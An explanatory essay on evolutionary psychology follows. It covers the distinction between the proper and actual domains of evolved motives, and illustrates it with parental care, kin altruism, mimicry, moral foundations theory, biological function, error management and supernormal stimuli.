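# Proper and actual domains of evolved motives

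## What are the proper and actual domains of a motive?

The proper domain of an evolved motive is the range of things that natural selection shaped it to respond to, and its actual domain is the range of things that in fact trigger it. The urge to care for babies shows how the two can differ. Human babies stay helpless for years, and ancestors who felt drawn to feed and protect their own babies raised more of them, so one's own baby is in the proper domain of the urge. A puppy has big eyes, a round head and a clumsy walk, and many people who meet one want to pick it up and look after it, so it is in the actual domain but outside the proper one.

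Some experimental evidence suggests that babies and puppies engage the same psychological mechanism. In *Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies*, Golle, Lisibach and colleagues (2013) showed 24 people cute and less cute faces of human infants, and showed 24 others cute and less cute faces of puppies. Everyone then rated the cuteness of human infants. The earlier faces shifted the ratings in both groups, as one would expect if a single process codes cuteness in both species. But the experiment measured only perceived cuteness, and people may find two creatures equally cute without being equally motivated to care for them.

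### The evolutionary background

Biologists call a trait an adaptation if it exists because its effects helped ancestors to reproduce. A by-product is a trait that selection did not favour in itself but that results from one it did. Bone is hard because hard bones supported ancestors' bodies, but its whiteness is a by-product of the calcium salts it contains and gave ancestors no advantage. On the standard account, care for one's own infants is an adaptation and tenderness toward puppies is a by-product of it. *Too Cute for Words*, a study of the emotion that cuteness evokes, describes attention to infant features as "presumably" adaptive because it makes adults respond to the needs of their own offspring and, in a few species, of other closely related infants.

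Whether a trait is an adaptation depends on its history, not on whether it is useful today. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, write in *Origins of domain specificity* (1994) that benefits to a person's well-being or to society play "no role in explaining how such designs came into existence". Their example is sexual jealousy, which may do nobody any good and still be part of human nature because it once aided reproduction.

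The same point separates psychological explanations from evolutionary ones. Suppose someone stops to stroke a puppy. The psychological explanation is that the puppy looked sweet and made the person feel tender. The evolutionary explanation is that people descend from ancestors who felt tenderness at such sights and raised more children as a result. Both explanations can be true. A parent who gets up at three in the morning for a crying baby is thinking about the baby, not about how many descendants they will have.

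Selection affects behaviour through the mind. Sperber and Hirschfeld (1999), in *Culture, Cognition, and Evolution*, use Cosmides and Tooby's phrase "missing link" to describe the mind's place between genes and behaviour. The link was missing because earlier evolutionary accounts of social life went straight from genes to behaviour. People inherit a motivational mechanism, a psychological system that turns certain inputs into a drive to act. Because the wrong object can also supply those inputs, people can behave in ways that selection never favoured.

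Altruism toward relatives is the case with a formula. A disposition to help others at one's own expense looks like something that selection should weed out. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed how it can spread when the others are kin. Relatives are likely to carry copies of the same genes, so a helper who has fewer offspring may still leave more copies of a gene for helping, through the relatives who benefit. Hamilton's rule states the condition under which selection favours the help:

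r × b > c

The cost c is the number of offspring that the helper forgoes, and the benefit b is the number of extra offspring that the recipient has. The relatedness r is roughly the probability that the recipient shares the helper's copy of a given gene by common descent. It is 1/2 for a child or a full sibling, 1/4 for a niece or a half-sibling and 1/8 for a first cousin. Suppose helping costs the helper one offspring and gives the recipient three. Selection favours helping a full sibling, because r × b is 1.5, which is more than the cost of 1, but not a first cousin, for whom r × b is 0.375. Selection here favours help that raises the helper's inclusive fitness, which is an individual's own reproduction, leaving out whatever it owes to the help of others, plus the individual's effects on the reproduction of relatives, with each effect weighted by r.

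Hamilton's rule concerns the average results of an inherited disposition over many generations, so individuals don't have to calculate anything. They couldn't do the calculation anyway, because they can't see relatedness. A mechanism for helping kin has to rely on cues that usually accompany kinship, such as growing up in the same household, and an unrelated child who grew up there also has that cue. The proper domain of kin altruism is therefore kin, while its actual domain is anyone who has the cues.

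### Sperber's definitions

Dan Sperber, the French anthropologist who named the two domains, came to them from the study of culture. In an interview reported in *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution*, Sperber traced his interest in cultural evolution to the mid-1980s, when the founder of the journal *Cognition* asked him to review a paper by Cosmides and Tooby. His essay *The modularity of thought and the epidemiology of representations* (1994) took up the old puzzle of how human cultures can differ as much as they do if the mind consists largely of specialised parts. These parts are modules, which, according to Samuels (2026) in *Modularity*, cognitive scientists typically understand as mental components that are in some suitable way distinct and specialised. How specialised they have to be has long been disputed.

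A later article, Sperber and Hirschfeld's *The cognitive foundations of cultural stability and diversity* (2004), defines both terms. A module is an adaptation to some range of things that posed problems or offered opportunities in the ancestral environment, such as snakes or human faces. Its function is to process inputs of that kind, and those inputs are its proper domain. But a snake detector can't directly detect that something is a snake, so it relies on input conditions, which are detectable features an item must show before the module will process it. The article then defines the actual domain: "All inputs meeting the input conditions of a module constitute its actual domain."

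A motive's proper and actual domains overlap, but Sperber and Hirschfeld think they are unlikely ever to be exactly the same, if only because recognition is a matter of probabilities. Items in the actual domain but not the proper one are false positives, such as a piece of wood mistaken for a snake. Items in the proper domain but not the actual one are false negatives, such as a snake mistaken for a piece of wood. In *Modularity and Relevance*, Sperber calls input conditions "an imperfect but effective way" of picking out the right items. A module for understanding speech might respond to certain patterns of sound because they are nearly always speech where its owner lives, but the nonsense verse of "Jabberwocky" can also trigger it.

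Past regularity makes the conditions effective. This point does not depend on accepting modularity. *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* contains much the same principle, that evolved mechanisms use inputs that were reliably present in the environment over many generations.

Other organisms can benefit from the difference between proper and actual domains. Many insect-eating birds can recognise wasps, which are dangerous to eat. Hover flies are good food for the same birds, but they have evolved black and yellow stripes that resemble a wasp's. The stripes meet the input conditions of the birds' wasp detector, so hover flies fall within its actual domain but outside its proper domain, and they survive because the birds avoid them. Camouflage instead produces false negatives, in which a detector misses something that belongs to its proper domain.

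In *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this on wild great tits in a wood near Cambridge. They scanned real flies and wasps, used a computer to morph one into the other, and printed the results in colour, including some forms that looked more wasp-like to a human eye than any living hover fly. They put the printed insects on the lids of small dishes, with a mealworm under each fly and nothing under each wasp. The birds showed no preference on the first day, but three weeks later dishes with flies made up 88% of the first 15 opened at each feeder. The researchers then added the intermediate forms, all with mealworms underneath. The birds tended to leave the more wasp-like ones until later, so a closer resemblance gave more protection.

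After about ten more days of practice, however, the birds could tell even the closest mimics from the wasps, so the boundary of an actual domain can evidently shift with experience. The birds' indifference on the first day also suggests that "wasp detector" should refer to whatever enables a bird to pick out wasps, whether innate or learned. This fits Sperber's view that most innate modules are learning mechanisms from which more specific modules develop.

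Humans exploit the gap between proper and actual domains in one another far more than any other species does. People constantly need to attract and direct attention, and Sperber and Hirschfeld point out that a dependable way to do it is to make something that meets the input conditions of a module everybody has. The face-recognition module responds to simple visual patterns that, in a world without artefacts, almost only faces produce. A painter can produce them with a few strokes. Portraits, caricatures and masks therefore fall within the actual domain of face recognition, and each is what Sperber and Hirschfeld call a cultural domain of the module, a type of thing that people produce to activate it. Caricatures also exaggerate the features that matter for recognition, which makes them supernormal stimuli that trigger the module more effectively than real faces do.

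A cultural domain usually lies outside the proper domain, since a mask, for example, is not a face. Make-up is an exception. A made-up face is a real face, which the module is meant to process, but someone has altered it to look younger or healthier than it is. Something can therefore be cultural and still belong to the proper domain. A cultural domain also need not consist of objects. Through pictures and talk, people also use their capacity for classifying animals on dinosaurs, dragons and the wolf that preys on people. Children in modern societies learn about this wolf very early. Real wolves, as Sperber and Hirschfeld note, are not dangerous predators of humans, and few of these children will ever meet one outside a zoo.

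### From recognition to motivation

Most of these examples end in a classification (wasp, snake, face), which is right or wrong, whereas a motive ends in a drive to do something. Someone who feels tenderness toward a puppy knows that it is a dog, so the feeling is not a mistake about what the puppy is. Knowing this doesn't stop the feeling. Visual illusions are similar, in that two lines of equal length can still look unequal to someone who has just measured them.

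The structure carries over from recognition to motivation. A motive also has input conditions, things that selection shaped it to respond to, and other things that meet the conditions anyway. A response to something outside the proper domain is a misfire, a term that implies no criticism. Similarly, Viciana and Dumitru, in *Modules for All Seasons*, place Sperber and Hirschfeld's account among the "big mistake" explanations of culture, but add that "mistake" carries no value judgement. These explanations treat culture largely as a by-product of mechanisms that evolved for other purposes.

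In *Intuitive ethics*, Haidt and Joseph (2004) applied the distinction to moral feeling. They proposed a handful of moral modules, one of which takes signs of suffering as its input and produces compassion. Its proper domain is the sight of one's own child showing distress or fear, though they allow that it may once have included all kin. Its actual domain now includes other people's children, starving adults on television, footage of hunters clubbing baby seals, and the family dog moping when its owners leave for work. Compassion moves people to help, so the module's output is more than a label.

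The proposal grew into moral foundations theory, which holds that human moralities rest on several evolved sets of intuitions. Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Foundations Theory*, found that readers had trouble remembering which domain was which, so they called the proper domain the "original triggers" and the actual domain the "current triggers". For the care/harm foundation, the original triggers are signs of suffering, distress or neediness in one's own child. The current triggers include baby seals, cartoon characters with a child's proportions, and newspaper stories about adults suffering far away. For the fairness/cheating foundation, the original triggers are cheating and cooperation by the people one deals with directly. The current triggers include a broken vending machine that keeps a customer's dollar, which makes customers angry even though the machine has not cheated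 them.

The new names are easier to remember, but they lose the idea that a proper domain is a set of things in the world, whether or not they trigger the motive. A sick infant who shows no distress belongs to the proper domain of parental care but may well fail to trigger it. A list of triggers leaves out such false negatives. The entries are also less precise than they look. Graham and colleagues put marital fidelity among the current triggers of the fairness foundation, although people surely deal directly with their spouses.

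### Misfires and mismatch

The word "mismatch" has two meanings. Sperber and Hirschfeld use it for the gap between a module's proper and actual domains. Evolutionary psychologists more often use it for the gap between the environment in which a mechanism evolved and the one in which it now operates. Keeping the word for the second meaning reduces confusion.

Loud noises are a clear case of mismatch. Sperber and Hirschfeld (1999) explain that people automatically attend to sudden loud sounds, which were rare in the ancestral environment and very often meant danger. This disposition has not changed, but such sounds are everywhere in a modern city and seldom mean anything, so it misfires more often, causing distraction and annoyance.

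Misfires can also happen in the environment where a motive evolved. A stick could be mistaken for a snake a hundred thousand years ago, and hover flies deceive birds in the habitat where both evolved. The version of Sperber's essay in *The Debated Mind* gives an invented example. Animals called protorgs run away whenever they hear a certain noise or feel the ground shake in a certain way, but an elephant is coming only when the two occur together. The protorgs therefore waste a lot of energy running from nothing, even under the conditions in which their alarm evolved. Their descendants acquire a device that responds only to both cues at once, and they outcompete the protorgs for food. Selection can narrow the gap between the proper and actual domains, but it is unlikely to close it as long as the animals can detect only cues.

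The reverse combination also occurs. When a toddler screams at the sight of a vaccination needle, the parent feels a strong urge to snatch the child away. One's own child in distress is central to the proper domain of parental care, so the motive isn't misfiring. But the environment is new, because it now includes injections that hurt children and protect them from disease.

Novelty alone does not put a thing outside a proper domain. *From computers to cultivation* discusses the concept of *Tyrannosaurus rex* that many children have. No human ancestor met one, so selection cannot have favoured the concept as such. Still, a tyrannosaur is arguably just the type of thing that a system for recognising predators is for. Whether it falls inside the proper domain depends on whether that domain is "predators" or "the predators that were around at the time".

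## How can we tell what a mechanism evolved to respond to?

We can describe what selection favoured in more than one way for every motive, just as we can for the recognition of predators. Philosophers usually use a theory of biological function to choose between these descriptions. If the function of parental care is to help certain infants, then those infants are its proper domain, and the problem becomes working out the function.

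### Functions come from history

On the selected-effects account, a trait's function is, roughly, whatever earlier copies of the trait did that caused more copies to exist. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, one of the account's main defenders, explains it in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989). Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestors survive, so pumping is the heart's function. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has that function, which is hard to explain if a function is just what a thing currently does.

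The philosopher Karen Neander gave a similar definition for physiology in 1991, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. In her definition, the relevant effects are those that raised the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and so led selection to favour the genes behind the trait. This fits kin altruism, which often benefits somebody else's children.

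Millikan accepts the odd consequence that if molecules happened to come together into an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would pump but have no function, because it would have no history. By the same reasoning, a double of a loving parent would feel tender toward babies, but the tenderness would have only an actual domain, not a proper one.

The answer also depends on which part of a mechanism's evolutionary history counts. Penguins' flippers descend from forelimbs that selection favoured for flight, but flippers are not for flying. Some philosophers therefore argue that a trait's function depends on recent selection. If they are right, a motive's proper domain can change. Tenderness may have begun in early mammals as care for one's own young and acquired a wider proper domain later, if human ancestors came to benefit from helping other people's infants.

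Christie, Brusse and colleagues criticise the account in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?*, arguing that pointing to the effect a trait was selected for does not, as a rule, explain why a population has it. Shea (2024), in *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?*, replies that a theory of what mental states represent needs only outcomes that selection has systematically stabilised. The same is arguably true of the idea of a proper domain.

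### The frog and the speck

A frog flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In its natural habitat this usually gets it a fly. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the frog to argue that selection can't settle what such a response is for. If flies and small dark moving things always went together where frogs evolved, then the response was equally adaptive whether we describe it as snapping at flies or as snapping at small dark moving things.

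What counts as a mistake depends on how we describe what a mechanism is for. Suppose a frog snaps at a small dark pellet rolled past it. The snap is a mistake if the response is for catching flies or food, but not if it is for catching small dark moving things.

The usual reply is that selection favours a trait for the effects that helped animals survive and reproduce. The heart's thumping always accompanied its pumping, but the thumping did no good. This reply rules out effects that merely accompanied useful ones, but it doesn't decide between specks and food as what the frog's mechanism evolved to detect, because both mattered. Frogs got fed by detecting specks, and detecting specks helped because the specks were food. Neander describes a similar chain of effects, which starts with a gene that alters an antelope's haemoglobin. The antelope takes up more oxygen, so it can move to higher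 ground, where it finds richer pasture and becomes healthier and more likely to reproduce. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects.

Philosophers disagree about what a frog's visual state represents when the frog snaps at prey. Millikan holds that it represents frog food, because snapping only helped the prey-catching system survive when food was there. Neander holds that it represents something small, dark and moving, because a frog's eye can't respond to nutritional value and so selection can't have favoured it for doing so. Frogs can make mistakes on Neander's view too, since one with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs.

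No answer has satisfied everyone. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga uses dragonflies hunting mosquitoes to separate two difficulties. First, several events lead to the dragonfly's response, including the mosquito flying past and the pattern of light it casts on the retina. Second, the mosquito has many properties that mattered in the dragonfly's evolution, including being small, nutritious and free of poison. In Artiga's view, Millikan's theory can rule out the pattern of light but can't determine which of the mosquito's properties the dragonfly evolved to respond to.

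These are theories of what a perceptual state represents, but Sperber's distinction does not need a full theory of representation. In his terms, being small, dark and moving is already the input condition. If small, dark, moving specks were also the proper domain, the actual and proper domains would coincide, and almost nothing a healthy frog snapped at could be a false positive. The distinction therefore needs an answer closer to Millikan's, although whether the proper domain is flies, insects or food remains an open question.

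A story by the philosopher Paul Pietroski suggests that what a mechanism evolved to respond to need not match what the animal wants. The imaginary kimu are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them see red. These kimu enjoy the sight, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. There they happen to be safe from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only because it keeps the kimu away from snorf. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's inner state on seeing red represents the absence of snorf. Pietroski objects that the kimu may know nothing about snorf and would eagerly run toward a red flag in the middle of a crowd of snorf. For motives, one can accept both points, because the kimu can want to see red while the proper domain of this motive is places without snorf.

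### Which infants is parental care for?

The proper domain of parental care has at least three candidates: one's genetic offspring, the infants one is raising, or any infant of a group that rears its children cooperatively. The last possibility draws on the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy's argument that human mothers evolved with a lot of help from grandmothers, older children and other members of the group.

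Suppose a couple adopts an unrelated baby. If parental care evolved to respond to genetic offspring, their care is a misfire, like tenderness toward a puppy. If it evolved to respond to the infants one is raising, the baby enters the proper domain when the couple starts raising it. If it evolved to respond to any infant in the group, a baby born in the same community was in the proper domain before the adoption. A baby from another continent is a less clear case, since it joins the group only by being adopted. The couple may love the baby equally whichever of these accounts is true.

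Even if Hrdy's account of ancestral life is correct, it does not settle whether unrelated infants belong to the proper domain. As with the frog, we also need to know why selection favoured the response. If most infants in a small band were relatives, "infant of the group" would be a feature that usually indicated kin, as the speck usually indicated a fly, and unrelated infants would be outside the proper domain. But if people who helped with others' children later got help with their own, caring for unrelated infants would have benefited the carer directly, and those infants would be in the proper domain.

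### How finely to divide the problem

Parental care may not be a single thing with a single proper domain. The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths raised this difficulty, known as the grain problem, in 1999. Atkinson and Wheeler (2003), in *Evolutionary Psychology's Grain Problem and the Cognitive Neuroscience of Reasoning*, illustrate it with mate choice. Choosing a mate could be one problem or several, such as finding someone fertile and finding someone who will be a good parent. Finding someone fertile could in turn divide into finding someone young and finding someone healthy. No level of description seems more correct than the others.

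Sterelny and Griffiths concluded that evolutionary psychologists tend to get the explanation backwards. There is reason to call mate choice a single problem only if a single mechanism guides it. They add that social problems don't stay the same for long. Cheats create a need for ways to detect cheating, and better detection then favours better cheats.

If tenderness at the sight of a baby and lasting attachment to a particular child are separate mechanisms, we have to ask separately for each whether an adopted child is in its proper domain. The proper domain of tenderness might include all the infants in the group, while that of attachment might include only one's own.

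Looking for the mechanism first doesn't entirely solve the problem because, as Atkinson and Wheeler point out, mechanisms also have parts within parts. They borrow the biologist Richard Lewontin's question of whether the unit of evolution is the leg, the foot or a single toe. Still, they think researchers can cope with the grain problem by working in both directions, from ancestral problems to likely mechanisms and from known mechanisms to likely problems. For instance, damage to one part of the frontal lobes selectively impairs both social-contract reasoning and decisions that draw on emotional experience, while frontal damage in general has little effect on standard intelligence test scores. This gives some reason to treat social reasoning as a separate problem, a reason that a list of ancestral problems could not have supplied.

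Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023), in *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?*, describe a more practical response. Biologists had already divided the problem of surviving and reproducing into parts, with separate theories of parental investment, reciprocal altruism and so on. Evolutionary psychologists assumed that a mental mechanism corresponded to each theory. Selection may not have divided the mind along the same lines, so Nettle and Scott-Phillips regard the assumption as a starting point, to be revised if it produces no new predictions. This is a sensible way to begin research, but the assumption is not yet evidence about any particular proper domain.

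### The matching problem

The philosopher Subrena Smith raises a more sweeping objection in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2019), summarised for ProSocial World in *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn’t Possible* (2020). Smith argues that to explain a present-day mechanism by its evolution, one has to show that it does what selection favoured an ancestral mechanism for doing, and that it does so because it descends from that mechanism. This requires working out which ancestral mechanism goes with which modern one, which Smith calls the matching problem and thinks evolutionary psychologists can't solve. Minds leave no fossils, and even if modern and ancestral minds were alike, similar experiences in each generation, rather than inheritance, might have made them so. The grain problem makes matching harder, because nobody can match mechanisms without a principled way of telling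 one from another.

Smith accepts some evolutionary explanations, including that the eye-blink reflex evolved to protect the eye. Part of the evidence is that birds and all groups of mammals have the reflex. *Is evolutionary psychology impossible*, a reply by an evolutionary psychologist on the same website, argues that if comparing species can solve the matching problem for blinking, it can also solve it for psychological traits that humans share with other animals, such as maternal care. *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (2020), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, adds that nobody could show that exactly the same neurons were at work in our ancestors. Confidence in an evolutionary explanation can still grow as its predictions succeed and comparisons between species fit it.

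The reply is persuasive up to a point for parental care. Mammalian mothers feed and protect their young, so human ancestors must have done so too, and some mechanism must have moved them to do it. But this does not show which infants the mechanism evolved to respond to. On Hrdy's account, cooperative care sets humans apart from the other great apes, so we can't infer it from shared ancestry. The evolutionary psychologist who replied to Smith concedes that traits found only in humans are harder cases, and gives language as an example. Mutations in the gene FOXP2 disrupt language, and stretches of DNA that regulate the gene changed unusually fast in the human lineage, but the gene's other effects could explain that change.

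### Evidence that narrows the answer

The same reply to Smith lists what would count as evidence for a psychological adaptation: the ancestral environment posed a problem, solving it would have raised fitness, people have an ability that solves precisely this problem, and the ability develops in nearly everyone. An ability can seem to meet all these criteria without being an adaptation. If everybody could read and had forgotten that illiterate societies ever existed, reading would seem to qualify, although writing is too recent for reading to be an adaptation. Schmitt and Pilcher (2004), in *Evaluating evidence of psychological adaptation*, therefore recommend combining evidence from several disciplines, and apply this approach to cases such as pregnancy sickness and the fear of snakes.

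One kind of evidence is how well a mechanism's design fits its supposed task, which is easier to judge by comparing species. If parental care evolved to respond to one's own offspring, parents should be able to tell them from others wherever mix-ups are common. Lambs walk soon after birth and live in a flock, and a ewe learns the smell of her own lamb within hours and drives others away. Rat pups stay in the nest, and a mother rat will usually accept a strange pup that turns up there. Human parents are more like the rat. After mix-ups in hospitals, some families have raised other people's babies for years without noticing. But this doesn't show that human care evolved to respond to any infant, because human newborns can't wander off, so ancestral parents may have had little need for a better way to recognize their own.

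The effects of a behaviour on ancestral reproduction help to show how selective a mechanism needed to be. Suppose again that helping loses the helper one offspring and gives the recipient three, and that a carer helps every infant in their charge. If 95% of these infants are the carer's own children and the rest are unrelated, the average relatedness is 0.475. Then r × b is 1.425, which exceeds the one offspring lost, so selection favours the help even though some of it goes to the wrong infants. If only half are the carer's own, r × b falls to 0.75, and selection would favour being choosier.

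The kind of care matters too. A first cousin's child has a relatedness of 1/16, so selection favours helping it only if the child gains more than sixteen times what the helper loses in reproductive success. Holding the child for an hour could easily meet that condition, but raising it for fifteen years probably could not. Evidence that ancestors often minded one another's babies would therefore support a wide proper domain more strongly for brief care than for the kind of care that adoption involves. Close relatives' infants plausibly belong to the proper domain of both. Whether unrelated infants do depends on how much their carers got in return, which is hard to measure in people who lived a hundred thousand years ago.

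### Can culture add to a proper domain?

Sperber and Hirschfeld argue that people today can change a mechanism's proper domain, even though ancestral costs and benefits belong to the past. They suggest that humans, like other primates, need to know who belongs with whom and inherited a module for this task. Its proper domain is the group affiliations of other members of the species, which ancestors could infer from how individuals looked and behaved and how others reacted to them. People later added names and stereotypes, which helped them create new kinds of groups, such as castes. Sperber and Hirschfeld argue that castes are real categories with distinctive consequences for their members if a society recognises them as such. They conclude that any culturally constructed group in the module's actual domain is also in its proper domain.

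A caste consists largely of how people treat one another, including whom they will marry or eat with, so treating people as members of a caste helps to make the caste real. A mask, by contrast, never becomes a face, however long people treat it as one.

Selection can't have favoured recognising castes as such if no distant ancestor lived among them, but the selected-effects account can still count recognising them as a function. Millikan allows for derived functions, which a thing gets from the mechanism that produced it. If a mechanism for learning about groups has the function of making people sensitive to whichever groups matter locally, then a child in a caste society acquires a sensitivity whose derived function is to recognise castes. Sperber treats language similarly, and allows that the proper domain of a speech module may be speech in one particular language. But if the learning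 mechanism is only for groups of the kinds that ancestors had, such as families and bands, castes are false positives.

Sperber and Hirschfeld's conclusion is too strong. If every group that people believed in were in the module's proper domain, the module could never produce a false positive about which groups exist. Suppose villagers believe that a secret society of witches lives among them. The people they accuse are a real social category, because their neighbours shun them, but the society doesn't exist, so the belief in it is a false positive. A group should count as part of the proper domain only if membership in it has the kind of consequences that made groups worth tracking.

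People can also recognise a real group and be wrong about its nature. When asked about babies adopted at birth, South Asian children expected a Brahmin baby to grow up Brahmin even in a family of Untouchables. The Vezo of Madagascar say publicly that people become Vezo through their way of life, not by birth, but Vezo adults given a similar task reasoned as if birth decided it. Vezo children did so only when the adoptive parents came from a distant and dissimilar group. These experiments show how readily people treat social groups as inborn kinds, but not why selection favoured the underlying mechanism.

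Culture can add something to a proper domain only if membership in that domain depends on how people treat one another. An oath of brotherhood can create a real alliance, because being allies is a matter of what people do for each other, but it can't make the allies genetic relatives. Similarly, a couple who adopt a baby make it one of the infants they are raising, but not their genetic offspring.

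## Why do evolved motives respond to things they did not evolve for?

Evolved motives misfire partly because they rely on cues, since no animal can directly perceive that another is its offspring. How often they misfire also depends on how harmful mistakes are, whether other organisms imitate the cues, and how the environment has changed.

### Cues stand in for the thing itself

In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948), the biologist Niko Tinbergen collected examples of how few cues an animal may use. A hen runs to the rescue when she hears a chick's distress call from behind a screen, but does nothing when she can see the chick struggling under a glass dome and can't hear it. Ignoring her own chick under the dome would be a false negative, and running to a good recording of the call would be a false positive.

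Animals also ignore cues they could use. Male grayling butterflies chase passing females, and in experiments they chased paper butterflies of every colour with equal vigour. Tinbergen long thought graylings were colour-blind, until tests showed that the same males preferred yellow and blue when looking for flowers.

Parts of what looks like a single motive can respond to different cues. A duck may rush to save a duckling of another species when she hears its distress call, then kill it when she sees that its markings differ from those of her own young. Such ducklings are in the actual domain of her urge to rescue, but not of whatever makes her tolerate a duckling once she has seen it.

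The effects of different cues also add up. A male grayling butterfly responds most to something dark that flutters close by. He responds less to a pale model that glides, but experimenters could increase his response equally well by painting the model dark or by making it flutter. An object that lacks some of the usual cues can therefore still trigger a response if it has enough of the others.

How good a substitute must be to trigger a motive depends on the animal's state. Tinbergen mentions a captive robin that mated with a dead companion and a hand-reared corn crake that mated with a human hand. He attributes such cases to an unusually strong sexual drive, common in isolated captive animals, which makes even a poor substitute sufficient. A motive's actual domain can thus widen when the animal has had no chance to satisfy it.

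### When false alarms are worth it

A cue only makes it more likely that something belongs to the proper domain. Whether selection favours a response at a given likelihood depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. For example, a parent who gets up at night to check on a faint cry loses a little sleep if it was a cat, but if the cry was their child's and they stay in bed, the child could die.

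Let p be the probability that a trigger is genuine, meaning that it belongs to the proper domain. Let B be what an animal gains in reproductive success by responding to a genuine trigger instead of ignoring it, and let C be what it loses by responding to a false one. Responding pays on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, so the threshold is

p > C / (B + C)

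If B is 98 and C is 2, the threshold is 2/100, or 2%. If 60% of triggers are genuine, the average gain per response is 0.6 × 98 − 0.4 × 2 = 58. If only 3% are genuine, 97 of every 100 responses are misfires, but the average gain is still 1. A high rate of misfires therefore doesn't prove that a mechanism has stopped doing what selection favoured it for.

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse named this the smoke detector principle, because people put up with a detector that goes off when they burn the toast so that they have one that reliably goes off in a fire. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives the example of an animal that hears a noise that might be a lion. The animal loses 100 calories if it flees and 10,000 if it is attacked. If fleeing gives complete protection, the animal does better on average by fleeing whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%. This is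 the same threshold as before, where C is 100 and B is the 9,900 calories the animal saves by fleeing from a real lion. When the chance is just above 1%, about 99 of every 100 flights are false alarms.

Nesse also applies the principle to medicine. Coughs and fevers are often stronger than the situation requires, so doctors can usually suppress them safely. Occasionally, though, the response is needed. For example, a patient whose cough is suppressed too much after surgery can develop pneumonia.

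In 2000, Martie Haselton and David Buss made a related argument about human judgement, called error management theory, and applied it to how men and women infer each other's thoughts. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* points out that, under this theory, animals may over-respond or under-respond, depending on which error does more harm. A ewe that suckled another ewe's lamb would have less milk for her own, which helps to explain why ewes are so choosy about which lambs they feed.

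Animals can also reduce both kinds of error by getting better at telling things apart. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (2024) describes a mathematical model in which the best degree of bias depends on the difference between the harms done by the two errors, while the best investment in discrimination depends on their sum. When both errors do serious harm, selection favours sharper discrimination more than a readiness to respond. Better information can also make a bias unnecessary. In the simulations of *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups* (2022), lone individuals and small cooperative groups evolved a bias against the more harmful error, but large groups made few errors of either kind without a bias.

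People today may over-respond because they have worked out for themselves that one mistake is worse than another, so over-response isn't necessarily a sign of an evolved bias. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, used a model and an experiment to separate the two possibilities. The present-day consequences of errors did affect people's choices, and they made more of the less serious errors and fewer of the more serious ones. In the model, a built-in bias could also distort beliefs, but unless it was strong, beliefs often still moved in the right direction.

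### Cues beyond the natural range

The consequences of errors explain why a mechanism responds to doubtful cues, but not why some animals prefer a fake to the real thing. Tinbergen found many cases of this in birds. In an early experiment, he and H. L. Booy gave herring gulls dummy eggs of various shapes and colours. Shape mattered, but the gulls sat on blue, yellow, black and white eggs equally readily. Red eggs were the exception, because gulls throw red objects out of the nest. A gull with a red egg kept starting to sit and then pecking at the egg instead.

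Tinbergen and his students later offered birds plaster eggs that varied in size and markings. Most birds preferred eggs that were larger and more boldly marked than their own. Some songbirds kept trying to sit on a bright blue dummy with black spots, though it was so big that they slid off. Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends continued the work in a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he decorated about 200 fake eggs, made others that were giant or square, and swapped them for real ones.

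The most famous of these experiments involved newly hatched herring gull chicks, which peck at the red patch on a parent's yellow bill to make the parent bring up food. Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck showed chicks a series of slightly altered model heads and compared how much the chicks pecked at each. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) describes the object that got the strongest response as a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, which looked nothing like a gull's head. The rod was a supernormal stimulus for the chicks, much as a caricature is for human face recognition.

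Psychologists have found a similar effect in learning, called peak shift. Suppose a pigeon gets food for pecking at a green light and nothing for pecking at a slightly yellower one. It will then tend to peck most at a light that is a little further from yellow than the rewarded one. A common explanation is that the pigeon has acquired both an attraction to lights like the rewarded one and an aversion to lights like the unrewarded one. A light slightly further from yellow is almost as attractive as the rewarded one but much less aversive, so the pigeon pecks at it more.

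Selection could have a similar effect over many generations. If ancestral gulls sometimes had to choose between an egg and something smaller, such as a pebble, but never came across anything egg-shaped that was larger than an egg, preferring the larger object would always have worked. No gull would have lost offspring by choosing something larger than an egg. Ross-Smith notes that some researchers consider peak shift and supernormal responses essentially the same, although psychologists usually study peak shift as a product of training and biologists usually study supernormal responses as innate.

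Some preferences of this kind seem to need no training. In *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals* (2024), 35 of the 46 newly hatched domestic chicks that made a choice went to a large red object before a smaller one. Animals can even prefer a trait that their own species lacks. Male least auklets, which are small seabirds, have no crest, but females prefer males with a crest like those of related species.

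In Tinbergen's original data, gull chicks pecked more at a model with a black patch than at one with a red patch, though biologists cited the experiment for decades as evidence that chicks preferred red. Tinbergen attributed the preference for black to having shown the red-patched model more often than the others, and later adjusted the figures without running the experiment with equal exposure. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) tested chicks with both unequal and equal exposure, using replicas of the models. Chicks that saw the red-patched model more often lost interest in it, and when all the models appeared equally often, chicks preferred red, as Tinbergen had guessed.

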